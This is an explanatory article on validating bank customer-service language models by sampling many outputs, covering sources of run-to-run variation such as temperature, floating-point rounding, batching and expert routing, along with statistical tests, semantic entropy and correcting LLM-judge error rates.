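# Validating a Language Model by the Distribution of Its Outputs

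## Why rerunning a language model does not validate it

Model validation means checking whether a model that someone else built is fit for a stated use. Banks have long had staff who do this for the formulas that price loans and estimate losses. Those staff now also have to validate language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which undermines the validator's most basic check, rerunning the model to see whether it reproduces the developer's result. The proposed replacement is to draw a sample of many answers and use it to test which answers the model could give and how often it would give each.

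Suppose a bank's app has an assistant, built on a language model, that tells customers whether they can dispute a card payment they describe. Every reply must also state the deadline for disputes, which is 120 days after the payment. A customer who doesn't know the deadline may miss it and lose the money, so the bank counts a reply with a missing or wrong deadline as a failure, however good the rest is. An independent validator, someone who had no part in building the assistant, has to decide whether it may go live. *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking* (Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, the validation of Ava, an assistant that answers customers of the German bank Commerzbank, and argues that classical validation frameworks fall short for models this opaque.

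### How a prompt becomes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt and what it has written so far to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. As *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) describes, a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the program samples the next token from them. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that ends the reply. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Under this definition, all the randomness comes from the random number.

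The operator can adjust how much chance gets in. The usual control is the temperature, T, which divides the scores before softmax does its work. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the assistant has written "You can dispute this payment within" and only three tokens could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
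|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 90 | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 60 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it more evenly, but the order of the tokens never changes. At temperature zero the program always takes the top-scoring token. Replies to the same prompt should then be identical, but numerical effects in the computation can still make them differ, as *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found for a large model on financial tasks.

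Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, illustrate the effect with a real model. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the single best music album, fifty times at each of three temperatures. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the answers at a temperature of 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0, and every other answer was *Abbey Road*. The album's share fell as the temperature rose, as the formula predicts, but the drop from 90% to 82% is only four answers out of fifty, which chance alone could easily produce.

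The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_(L−1))

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) call the full set of these probabilities the output distribution. It gives the probability of each possible output for one prompt at fixed settings, so it changes if the prompt or the temperature changes. A validator wants to know this distribution, but nobody can write it out in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. A validator can only sample from it. Each complete output sampled for a prompt is a run, and enough runs give a usable estimate of how likely the common outputs are, though a rare one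 may never appear.

### What the validator used to do

The validator's role is fairly settled in banking. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), validation generally falls to people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. They need the skill to criticise the model and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Federal Reserve guidance of the same name has since replaced the 2011 document and does not cover generative AI. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the US bank Wells Fargo, describes validation as a second line of defence. After the developers test the model, the validators review the results and run their own tests.

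Repeating the developer's work has been a large part of model validation. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko, who work at Canada's banking supervisor, argue in *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) that a model's documentation should be detailed enough for a third party to replicate how the developers built it. An ordinary formula must give the same number for the same inputs, so a different number means that somebody has made a mistake, which a patient validator can find. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still list replication of the output among the tests for generative models, but they warn that randomness in token selection can keep the output from being fully reproducible.

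Suppose that at each of the 100 tokens in a reply, a very confident assistant gives one option a probability of 98% and another 2%. Two runs would agree on a given token with probability 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, and on all 100 tokens with probability 0.9608^100, or about 2%. A validator who requires identical text would reject an unchanged assistant about 98 times out of 100.

Most of those mismatches would also be harmless. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) reports a test in which a model translated program code ten times per example. The ten translations of each example differed as text but did the same job.

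Rerunning the assistant once and checking only whether the answer is right can miss occasional errors. If the assistant leaves out the deadline in one reply out of twenty, a single rerun looks fine 95% of the time. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and heard several versions of this complaint. One said that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour. Thirteen people, ten of them doctoral students, cannot show how widespread the problem is, but the 95% figure does not depend on the interviews. Rauba and colleagues also point out that if you ask once, change the prompt and ask again, any difference between the two answers may be due to chance.

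Even if a rerun reproduced the original outputs, that would prove little about whether they are correct. An assistant that wrongly gives the deadline as 60 days in every reply would pass any rerun while misleading every customer. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) warn political scientists who use language models to label texts that a perfectly stable measure can still be biased.

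### Repeatability and reproducibility

A result is repeatable if the same party gets comparable results when it runs the system again under the same conditions, and reproducible if another party does. The bank's developers show repeatability if they run their test twice and find about the same share of replies without a correct deadline. To show reproducibility, the validator must also find a comparable share, working from the documented prompts and settings. The validator's result is stronger evidence, because a developer who repeats a test also repeats any mistake in it, including settings that nobody wrote down.

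The definitions above follow ACM, the computing society. In its *Artifact Review and Badging*, repeatability means the same team with the same experimental setup. Since ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a "reproduced" result is one that a different team gets with the same setup. ACM previously called this "replicated", and other fields still use the words differently. For Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, reproducibility means applying the same model to new data. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about H5N1 bird flu, it means rewording the question. GPT-5 scored 0.962 on reproducibility and 0.932 on repeatability, so its answers were slightly more alike across rewordings than across repeats of the same prompt. A reader using ACM's definitions would think these figures compared results from two laboratories.

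ACM borrowed its terms from metrology, the science of measurement, and kept the requirement that another team be able to obtain the measurement "with stated precision". Metrologists never expected identical readings. The JCGM, the international committee that standardises their terms, includes different places, operators and measuring systems in its reproducibility condition. Two laboratories that weigh the same sample under such conditions expect their results to differ slightly, and they state by how much. Exact agreement became the standard for software because it was achievable there. Validators who drop that standard for language models are returning to the metrologists' standard, provided they state the precision.

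### The case for judging the spread

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera draw that conclusion for research. They consider a replication successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the outputs are not identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends a modest version for everyday testing, taking 4, 8 or 16 samples per test item instead of one and reporting how much the scores vary.

Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (September 2026) makes the case most plainly for banking. It is a practitioner's article, published by an events company, that argues from professional experience rather than an experiment and ends by promoting a risk conference. But it gives a good example. A report that "faithfulness was 0.9" (how closely answers stick to their source material) gives a validator nothing to challenge. The article recommends instead reporting a mean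 of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04 over twenty runs on a named version of the test set, against a threshold of 0.85, with failures sent to human review and every run logged. Someone else can then repeat the procedure and check whether they get the same result.

The example also shows that a decision rule must state whether the threshold applies to the mean or to each run. The uncertainty of a mean over twenty independent runs is about 0.04/√20, or 0.009, so a mean of 0.88 is well above the threshold of 0.85. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of single runs will fall below 0.85. The article doesn't specify which test the validator meant, though it does insist that the average is not enough. If nineteen generated reports read well and the twentieth omits a party that it had to name, the mean can hide that omission, which is the same kind of fault as the bank's missing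 deadline.

Informa Connect slightly overstates the change when it presents this as a break with three decades in which validators assumed that the same model would give the same answer twice. Banks forecast their possible trading losses as a distribution, and validators have long checked these forecasts by counting how often the real losses exceeded a stated percentile. They could recompute a forecast exactly, but one day's loss could not show whether it was any good. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC describes the aim of such checks as "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

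Weather forecasters run their models many times because the atmosphere is chaotic, and small errors in the measured starting state can grow until a single forecast is badly wrong. The main European and American forecasting centres have done this since 1992, starting each run from a slightly different state. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 30 of its 50 members predict more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow, the forecaster can put the chance of that much rain at 60%. One day's weather can't confirm or refute that forecast, so forecasters collect all the days that had a 60% forecast and check whether that much rain fell on about 60% of them. A set of runs from a language model is also an ensemble, a sample of what the system could produce, and no single run can show whether the system is sound.

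Judging a system from a sample carries some risk of error. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is kept unless the data make it hard to believe. For the bank, the null hypothesis could be that the assistant fails on at most 1% of the questions customers ask. The validator draws 200 of these questions at random, runs the assistant once on each, and decides in advance to reject it if it fails on five or more. The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a system that meets the standard, and here it is about 5% for an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time. Power is the probability of rejecting a system that departs from the standard by a stated amount. Here it is about 97% against an assistant that fails 5% of the time but only 72% against one that fails 3% of the time, so an assistant with three times the allowed failure rate would pass more than a quarter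 of tests. The old checks perform poorly by the same measures. Demanding identical text had a false alarm rate of 98% in the example of the confident assistant, and reading a single reply has a power of 5% against an assistant that omits the deadline in one of every twenty replies.

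## Where the variation between runs comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program uses a random number between 0 and 1 to pick each token. At a temperature of 1, the bank's assistant writes "120" if the number is below 0.665, "90" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "60" if it is higher. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An operator who wants repeatable text can fix the seed or set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding).

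In practice, neither setting guarantees the same text. *WatchPoint* (2026), a system for testing AI programmers, ran one model twice at temperature zero on 980 coding tasks. On 113 of them, or 11.5%, the model passed in one run and failed in the other. The remaining variation comes from the arithmetic inside the model and from whatever the model interacts with.

### How rounding changes a word

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, then rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Floating-point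 addition is therefore not associative, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

Language models usually calculate in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 can only store numbers in steps of about 0.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds either of them to 1 first, both are rounded away and the total is 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

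These errors rarely matter, because the top token is usually well ahead of the next. But Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question that matched until they reached a near-tie. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore produced different words, and because each token depends on the text before it, everything after that point could differ too.

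Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are in three small models. The top token's score was typically at least 4 above the runner-up's, which makes it over 50 times as likely. At about 1% of tokens, though, the lead was under 0.1. Moving a model to a different type of chip shifted the lead by a median of 0.063. A token flips if the shift is larger than the lead and goes in the wrong direction, so the chances of a flip at one token, and of at least one flip in a reply of L tokens, are roughly

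p = ½ × P(lead < shift)

P(at least one flip) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If 1% of leads are under 0.1, about 0.63% are under 0.063, and p is about 0.3%. A 300-token reply then has a 61% chance of at least one flip, and a 1,000-token reply has a 96% chance. Cooper and colleagues' fuller version of this calculation typically predicted about 1.5 times as much divergence as they observed, so the true chances are probably somewhat lower. They also found that making the noise ten times smaller makes flips only ten times rarer, so extra precision never eliminates them.

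Even with a fixed seed, a tiny change in the probabilities can switch the token if the random number falls almost exactly on the boundary between "120" and "90".

### Other users' traffic

Rounding causes variation between runs only if the order of addition changes. People often attribute these changes in order to concurrency. Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. If a GPU adds each partial result to the total as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which calculation finishes first.

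*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes Yuan and colleagues' version of this explanation and argues that it misses the real cause. In the lab's test, a GPU multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, and the results are identical to the last bit. Some kernels, the small programs a GPU runs for each step of a calculation, add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but the lab says the kernels that compute a language model's output almost never need to.

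The lab attributes the variation to batching instead. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together, and its kernels divide up the additions differently depending on the number of requests. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core chip that has to add four numbers for each request. With one request, each core adds two of the numbers and the chip then combines the results. With four requests, each core handles whole requests, adding the numbers in each from left to right. With the three-digit numbers above, a bank customer whose request is processed alone at 3 a.m. would get 1,010, and one whose request is processed with three others at noon would get 1,000. The server would give the same results again for the same batch, but neither the customer nor the validator can see or control who else is using it. Standard kernels lack batch invariance,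 the property that a prompt's computed result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

The lab tested this at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences here. Concurrency can still matter elsewhere, since Cooper and colleagues describe a common method of splitting long sums in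 which the order of addition depends on which part finishes first.

A count of distinct texts is a poor measure of whether the differences matter. In the Feynman example, both birthplaces are correct. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of traffic. Traffic alone changed the text on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, although a user with one of those 33 problems could have received a right or a wrong answer depending on how busy the server was.

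### Routing between experts

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for every token and uses only the few that score highest. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, just as it can with words. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models, gives the example of a token sent to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another. Different experts do different calculations, so an error in the last digit can become a large difference within a single layer.

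*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports running the same texts through the same mixture-of-experts model in two programs, one for serving models and one for training them. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Making the training program reuse the serving program's choices halved the gap between the two programs' token probabilities, bringing it almost to the level of a similar model without experts, so routing explained most of the extra disagreement. Two runs on the same serving program would probably disagree less often, because the serving and training programs also differ in other ways.

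In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from a batch. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes how these models "drop" a token when there is no room for it, so that no expert processes it in that layer. What happens to one user's token therefore depends on other users' tokens in the batch, and *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker can exploit this. Exact arithmetic would not remove this variation, because the dependence is part of the model's design.

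### Chips, software and number formats

A validator who reruns a developer's test often has different equipment. Cooper and colleagues ran their three models at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA chip. The text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. The software chooses different kernels for each type of chip, and the chips also round differently inside their matrix units. Splitting a model over a different number of chips also changes the order of addition, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains.

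The number format has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) switched models from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same chip, and the outputs changed for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

Yuan and colleagues measured how such changes affect test scores by running models with twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using greedy decoding in BF16. One model's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems, since the competition has only 30. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating in FP32 reduced these standard deviations to zero and 0.12 points.

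Larger differences may have causes other than rounding. *Grounded Inference* (2026) cites a finding that changing only the serving program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points under greedy decoding. Serving programs also differ in their default settings for processing token scores, so they may not be following the same procedure. Cooper and colleagues nearly mistook a difference in prompts for a difference in hardware. The standard prompt template for one of their models, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between chips that would otherwise have agreed. A validator should check that the model received the same tokens before attributing a difference to the hardware.

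### Agents and their surroundings

In an agent, a language model works in steps, such as running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each result becomes part of the next prompt, so an early difference can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents that repair software. They tested each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in any configuration.

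The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks with different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software libraries, so the test no longer measured quite the same ability. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this effect.

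An agent's results can vary between runs even when the environment is reset each time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, restored the software to the same state before every run, but one agent's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

### What deterministic serving costs

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, now offer modes with batch-invariant kernels. These modes are slower because they can't choose the fastest order of addition for each batch. When Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 requests to a smaller Qwen model, standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and improving one kernel brought this down to 42. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that even one request that needs a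 deterministic answer can slow down everyone else's, cutting the server's total output by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

Newer systems make deterministic serving faster. CoRun keeps the standard kernels but processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests during generation. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. Detent keeps many of the fast kernels but fixes in advance the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues found that it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. They had tuned it for the traffic in each test, and with settings meant for other traffic it could take up to four times as long as when properly tuned. Still, a slowdown of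 4% to 17% is small enough that a bank could reasonably ask its provider for deterministic serving.

The bank would also need to check that it works. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang on two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category, including changes of batch size. The failures were differences in the raw token scores, which do not necessarily change the text. Their own system, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard modes of both programs.

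Neither CoRun nor Detent guarantees the same output on different hardware. Cooper and colleagues built kernels that fix the order of addition for most of the calculation on their three chip types. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and test, the text no longer differed between chips, and in the twelfth it differed on a single problem. They traced that difference to the attention step, which relates tokens to one another, because they had not fixed the order of addition there. Getting identical results on chips from different manufacturers is still an open problem.

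### Why determinism does not settle the question

Suppose an assistant leaves out the deadline in 5% of its replies when it samples freely, and the bank then pays for fully deterministic serving and fixes the seed. Each exact question now always gets the same reply, but that reply is still one draw from the output distribution. Over many different questions, the validator should still expect about 5% of the replies to lack the deadline. A customer who gets one of these replies and repeats the exact question will get it again. A different seed would produce failures on different questions, and rewording a question can turn a good reply into a bad one. The validator learns nothing more about the failure rate by rerunning the same test with the same seed.

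Testing at a temperature of zero can be misleading. In the deadline example, greedy decoding always picks "120", while at a temperature of 1 the assistant picks a wrong number 33.5% of the time. A validator who tests at zero would miss all of those errors if the live service samples at 1. Testing at zero can also understate performance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero, while another did about equally well at zero and at its usual setting. The validator therefore needs to test the settings that customers will get.

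The output of a deterministic run is also partly arbitrary. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the 80 Feynman texts to one, but adding the numbers in another fixed order could have produced a different text.

Reproducing a particular output is still useful. The bank can replay a bad reply to investigate it, and developers can tell whether a change in the text came from their new code or from noise. A shared seed can also help a customer check that a provider is running the promised model. But to measure how well a model performs, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many runs and reporting the average with error bars if there is enough computing power. Otherwise, they suggest a single greedy run in FP32.

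A validator's control over the variation between runs depends mainly on who runs the model. Validators who run it on their own servers can hold most of the sources below constant. Those who use it through a provider often have to estimate the variation by sampling repeated outputs instead, and the provider may also change the model without notice.

| Source of variation | Who controls it | What the validator can do |
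|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The operator, through the temperature and seed | Remove it or fix it, but sample at the live settings to estimate the failure rate |
| Order of addition that depends on the batch | The provider, through its kernels, and other users, through their traffic | Fix it with batch-invariant serving; otherwise sample at busy and quiet times |
| Near-ties between experts | The same parties, because rounding causes the switches | Fix it by fixing the arithmetic; otherwise sample |
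| Limited room in each expert | The model's designer and other users | Fix it by controlling the whole batch on a private server; otherwise sample |
| Chip type, number of chips, serving software and number format | Whoever runs the servers | Fix it on a private server; with a provider, ask for a fixed setup or sample |
| Changing text in the prompt, such as the date | The operator, through the prompt template | Fix it during the test, then sample the values that will occur in use |
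| An agent's tools, resources and surroundings | The validator during testing; the operator and outside services in use | Fix the starting state and resource limits, and sample the rest over several days |

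## What counts as the forecast, what counts as the observation, and how text is graded

When a weather service runs its model 50 times to predict tomorrow's rainfall, the 50 runs are the forecast and the rainfall measured tomorrow is the single observation. With a language model, it is less clear which is which. A validator can sample as many outputs as the budget allows, but often no later event can serve as the observation. For example, if a customer asks a bank's assistant to explain a fee in simple words, nothing that happens later will show which explanation was right.

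Weather forecasters choose the differences between their starting states so that the spread of their runs shows how wrong the forecast might be. They can then use the share of runs with rain to estimate the chance of rain. A language model's spread depends on its sampling settings instead. If 30 of 50 runs of the assistant say "120 days", the validator learns that the assistant gives this answer about 60% of the time, but that does not by itself justify thinking the deadline has a 60% chance of being 120 days.

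Forecasters can also average their runs. *Separating the signal from the noise*, from ECMWF, the main European forecasting centre, explains that the average has a smaller error because it smooths out unpredictable features. Fifty texts from a language model can't be averaged until a grader turns them into numbers, so any claim about their distribution depends partly on the grader.

### Four versions of the comparison

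A validator who calls a set of runs an ensemble still has to say what the ensemble forecasts. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs different data.

A validator can treat runs of a trusted version as the forecast and outputs of a new version as the observations, then test whether the new outputs could plausibly have come from the trusted version. The data are easy to collect, because the validator can draw hundreds of runs from each version and nobody has to know the right answers. But a match only shows that the system has not changed noticeably, so the test will miss any fault that the new version shares with the trusted one.

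The share of runs that give a particular answer can also be a probability forecast, with the true answer as the observation. Suppose that for each of many payments, the assistant says in 80% of runs that the customer can dispute it. If these shares are good probabilities, the customer can dispute about 80% of those payments. This check needs questions with known answers and several runs of each. Scoring rules can then measure the gap between shares and outcomes. However, the shares change with the temperature, even though temperature doesn't affect what the model has learned. Training also affects the shares, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the answers of models trained to follow instructions may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain.

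The closest match to weather forecasting is the validator's own report. If the validator reports that the assistant will fail on 1% of customers' questions, that is a forecast, and the replies customers later receive are the observations. If the forecast is right, a month with 2,000 replies should usually contain between 11 and 29 failures, and 60 would be strong evidence against it. This check requires a graded sample of live replies, so it can only happen after launch. The forecast could be wrong for several reasons, for example because customers ask different questions from those in the test or because the provider has changed the model. The check tests the validator more than the assistant, since an accurate forecast of 30% failures would pass even though the assistant is bad.

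Finally, the validator can compare the outputs with the spread of human answers. This makes sense when the model is supposed to stand in for people, as in a simulated survey. One researcher Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted a distribution that "matches the output of actual people". The validator needs answers to the same prompts from a stated group of people. Those people may be wrong. If a quarter of customers believe the deadline is 60 days, an assistant that matches them will give the wrong deadline in a quarter of its replies.

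The choice of human raters can also decide the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.006 to 0.072 on four measures of quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. However, the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's earlier scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone.

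A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a bank's old assistant gives the deadline as 60 days in every reply, a validator has reported that 100% of its replies fail, and the bank's staff always say 120 days. The bank then tests two replacements, one that faithfully copies the old assistant and one that always says 120 days.

| Check | Faithful copy | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
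| Same distribution as the old assistant | Pass | Fail |
| Shares of answers agree with the true answer | Fail | Pass |
| Reported failure rate of 100% comes true | Pass | Fail |
| Same spread as the staff's answers | Fail | Pass |

A bank that only compared versions would keep the fault and reject the repair.

### How researchers read a set of outputs

All four checks require someone to decide when two texts differ in a way that matters. The thirteen researchers in the interviews had no shared method for this. They talked about typical outputs, spread and outliers, but mostly judged them by reading, which one called an "impression test". Another described asking for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots might differ, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and the researcher wasn't sure whether to call such stories similar. To the participants, consistency meant that the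 meaning stayed the same, while the style could vary.

Participants often read five to ten outputs per prompt. That is enough to notice a pattern in every output, such as every dog being called Fido, but between 60% and 77% of samples that size would contain no example of a fault that affects one reply in twenty. Participants found reading many more outputs overwhelming, and about 61% said they often started with automatic measures instead, although some found that these didn't fit their task.

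Reif and colleagues built a tool, GROVE, that draws many outputs as paths through a single graph and merges the words they share. Crowdworkers judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph than with a plain list. The list was better by about 6 points for questions about the details of one set, and by 10 points for finding specific differences between two sets. A validator looking for an occasional missing deadline is checking details, so a picture of the whole distribution is unlikely to replace checking each reply.

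### Turning text into something countable

The simplest way to grade an answer is to check whether it exactly matches an answer key. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that automatic grading is straightforward when correctness is unambiguous, as in multiple-choice questions or programming tasks with tests. Exact matching works badly on free text, where "120 days" and "one hundred and twenty days" are both right.

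A rule check is more flexible. The bank could write a program that passes any reply containing "120 days". This takes little compute and always grades the same reply the same way, but it can fail correct replies and pass wrong ones. If a customer paid on 14 November 2026, the rule would fail a reply that correctly gives the deadline as 14 March 2027. It would also pass a reply that wrongly says "the limit used to be 120 days but is now 60". The bank can add more rules, but only for cases it has thought of.

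Another approach is to group replies by meaning and measure how widely they spread over the groups. The usual measure is semantic entropy. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, the validator samples several replies to one prompt, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two replies have the same meaning if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model usually judges entailment. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains that the program compares each new reply with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

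In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the share of each group is its number of replies, |C_k|, divided by the total number of replies, K:

p_k = |C_k| / K

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose seven of ten replies give the deadline as 120 days, two as 90 and one as 60. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten replies meant the same thing, even in different words, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten meant different things. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 here.

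Other versions use the model's probabilities for the replies in each group instead of counting the replies. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* argues that these probabilities can be very sensitive to small changes in the model. Counting avoids this problem and works when a provider returns only text, but ten replies give only a rough estimate of each group's share.

Informa Connect reports that the validation study of Commerzbank's assistant used semantic entropy to measure how much repeated responses differed in meaning. But semantic entropy measures only spread, so an assistant that always says 60 days gets the best possible score, 0, even if that is wrong. Harmless differences can also raise the score. If two replies both say 120 days but one adds a phone number, the longer reply entails the shorter one but not the reverse, so the method puts them in different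 groups. The bank could avoid this by extracting the deadline from each reply before grouping.

Embeddings are a faster way to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures their similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

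*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) puts two replies in the same group if their similarity score is above 0.75. A different threshold would give different groups and a different entropy. Embeddings are also a risky way to check deadlines, because two long replies that differ only in whether they say 120 or 60 days may have very similar embeddings. Similarity scores can still be useful for comparing whole sets of outputs, as can string kernels, which compare texts by the fragments they share.

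When none of these methods can apply the standard, validators often use another language model as the grader. It receives the prompt, the reply and a description of what a good reply must contain, and it returns a pass or fail, a score or, if given two replies, a preference between them. It can recognise that 14 March is the right date, but it can also make mistakes that distort the measured failure rate.

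### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

Two numbers describe a pass-or-fail grader. If "positive" means that a reply has failed, sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the grader fails, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Suppose people have checked the bank's grader and found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader will fail a share p of all replies:

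p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts bad replies that the grader catches and the second counts good replies that it fails by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

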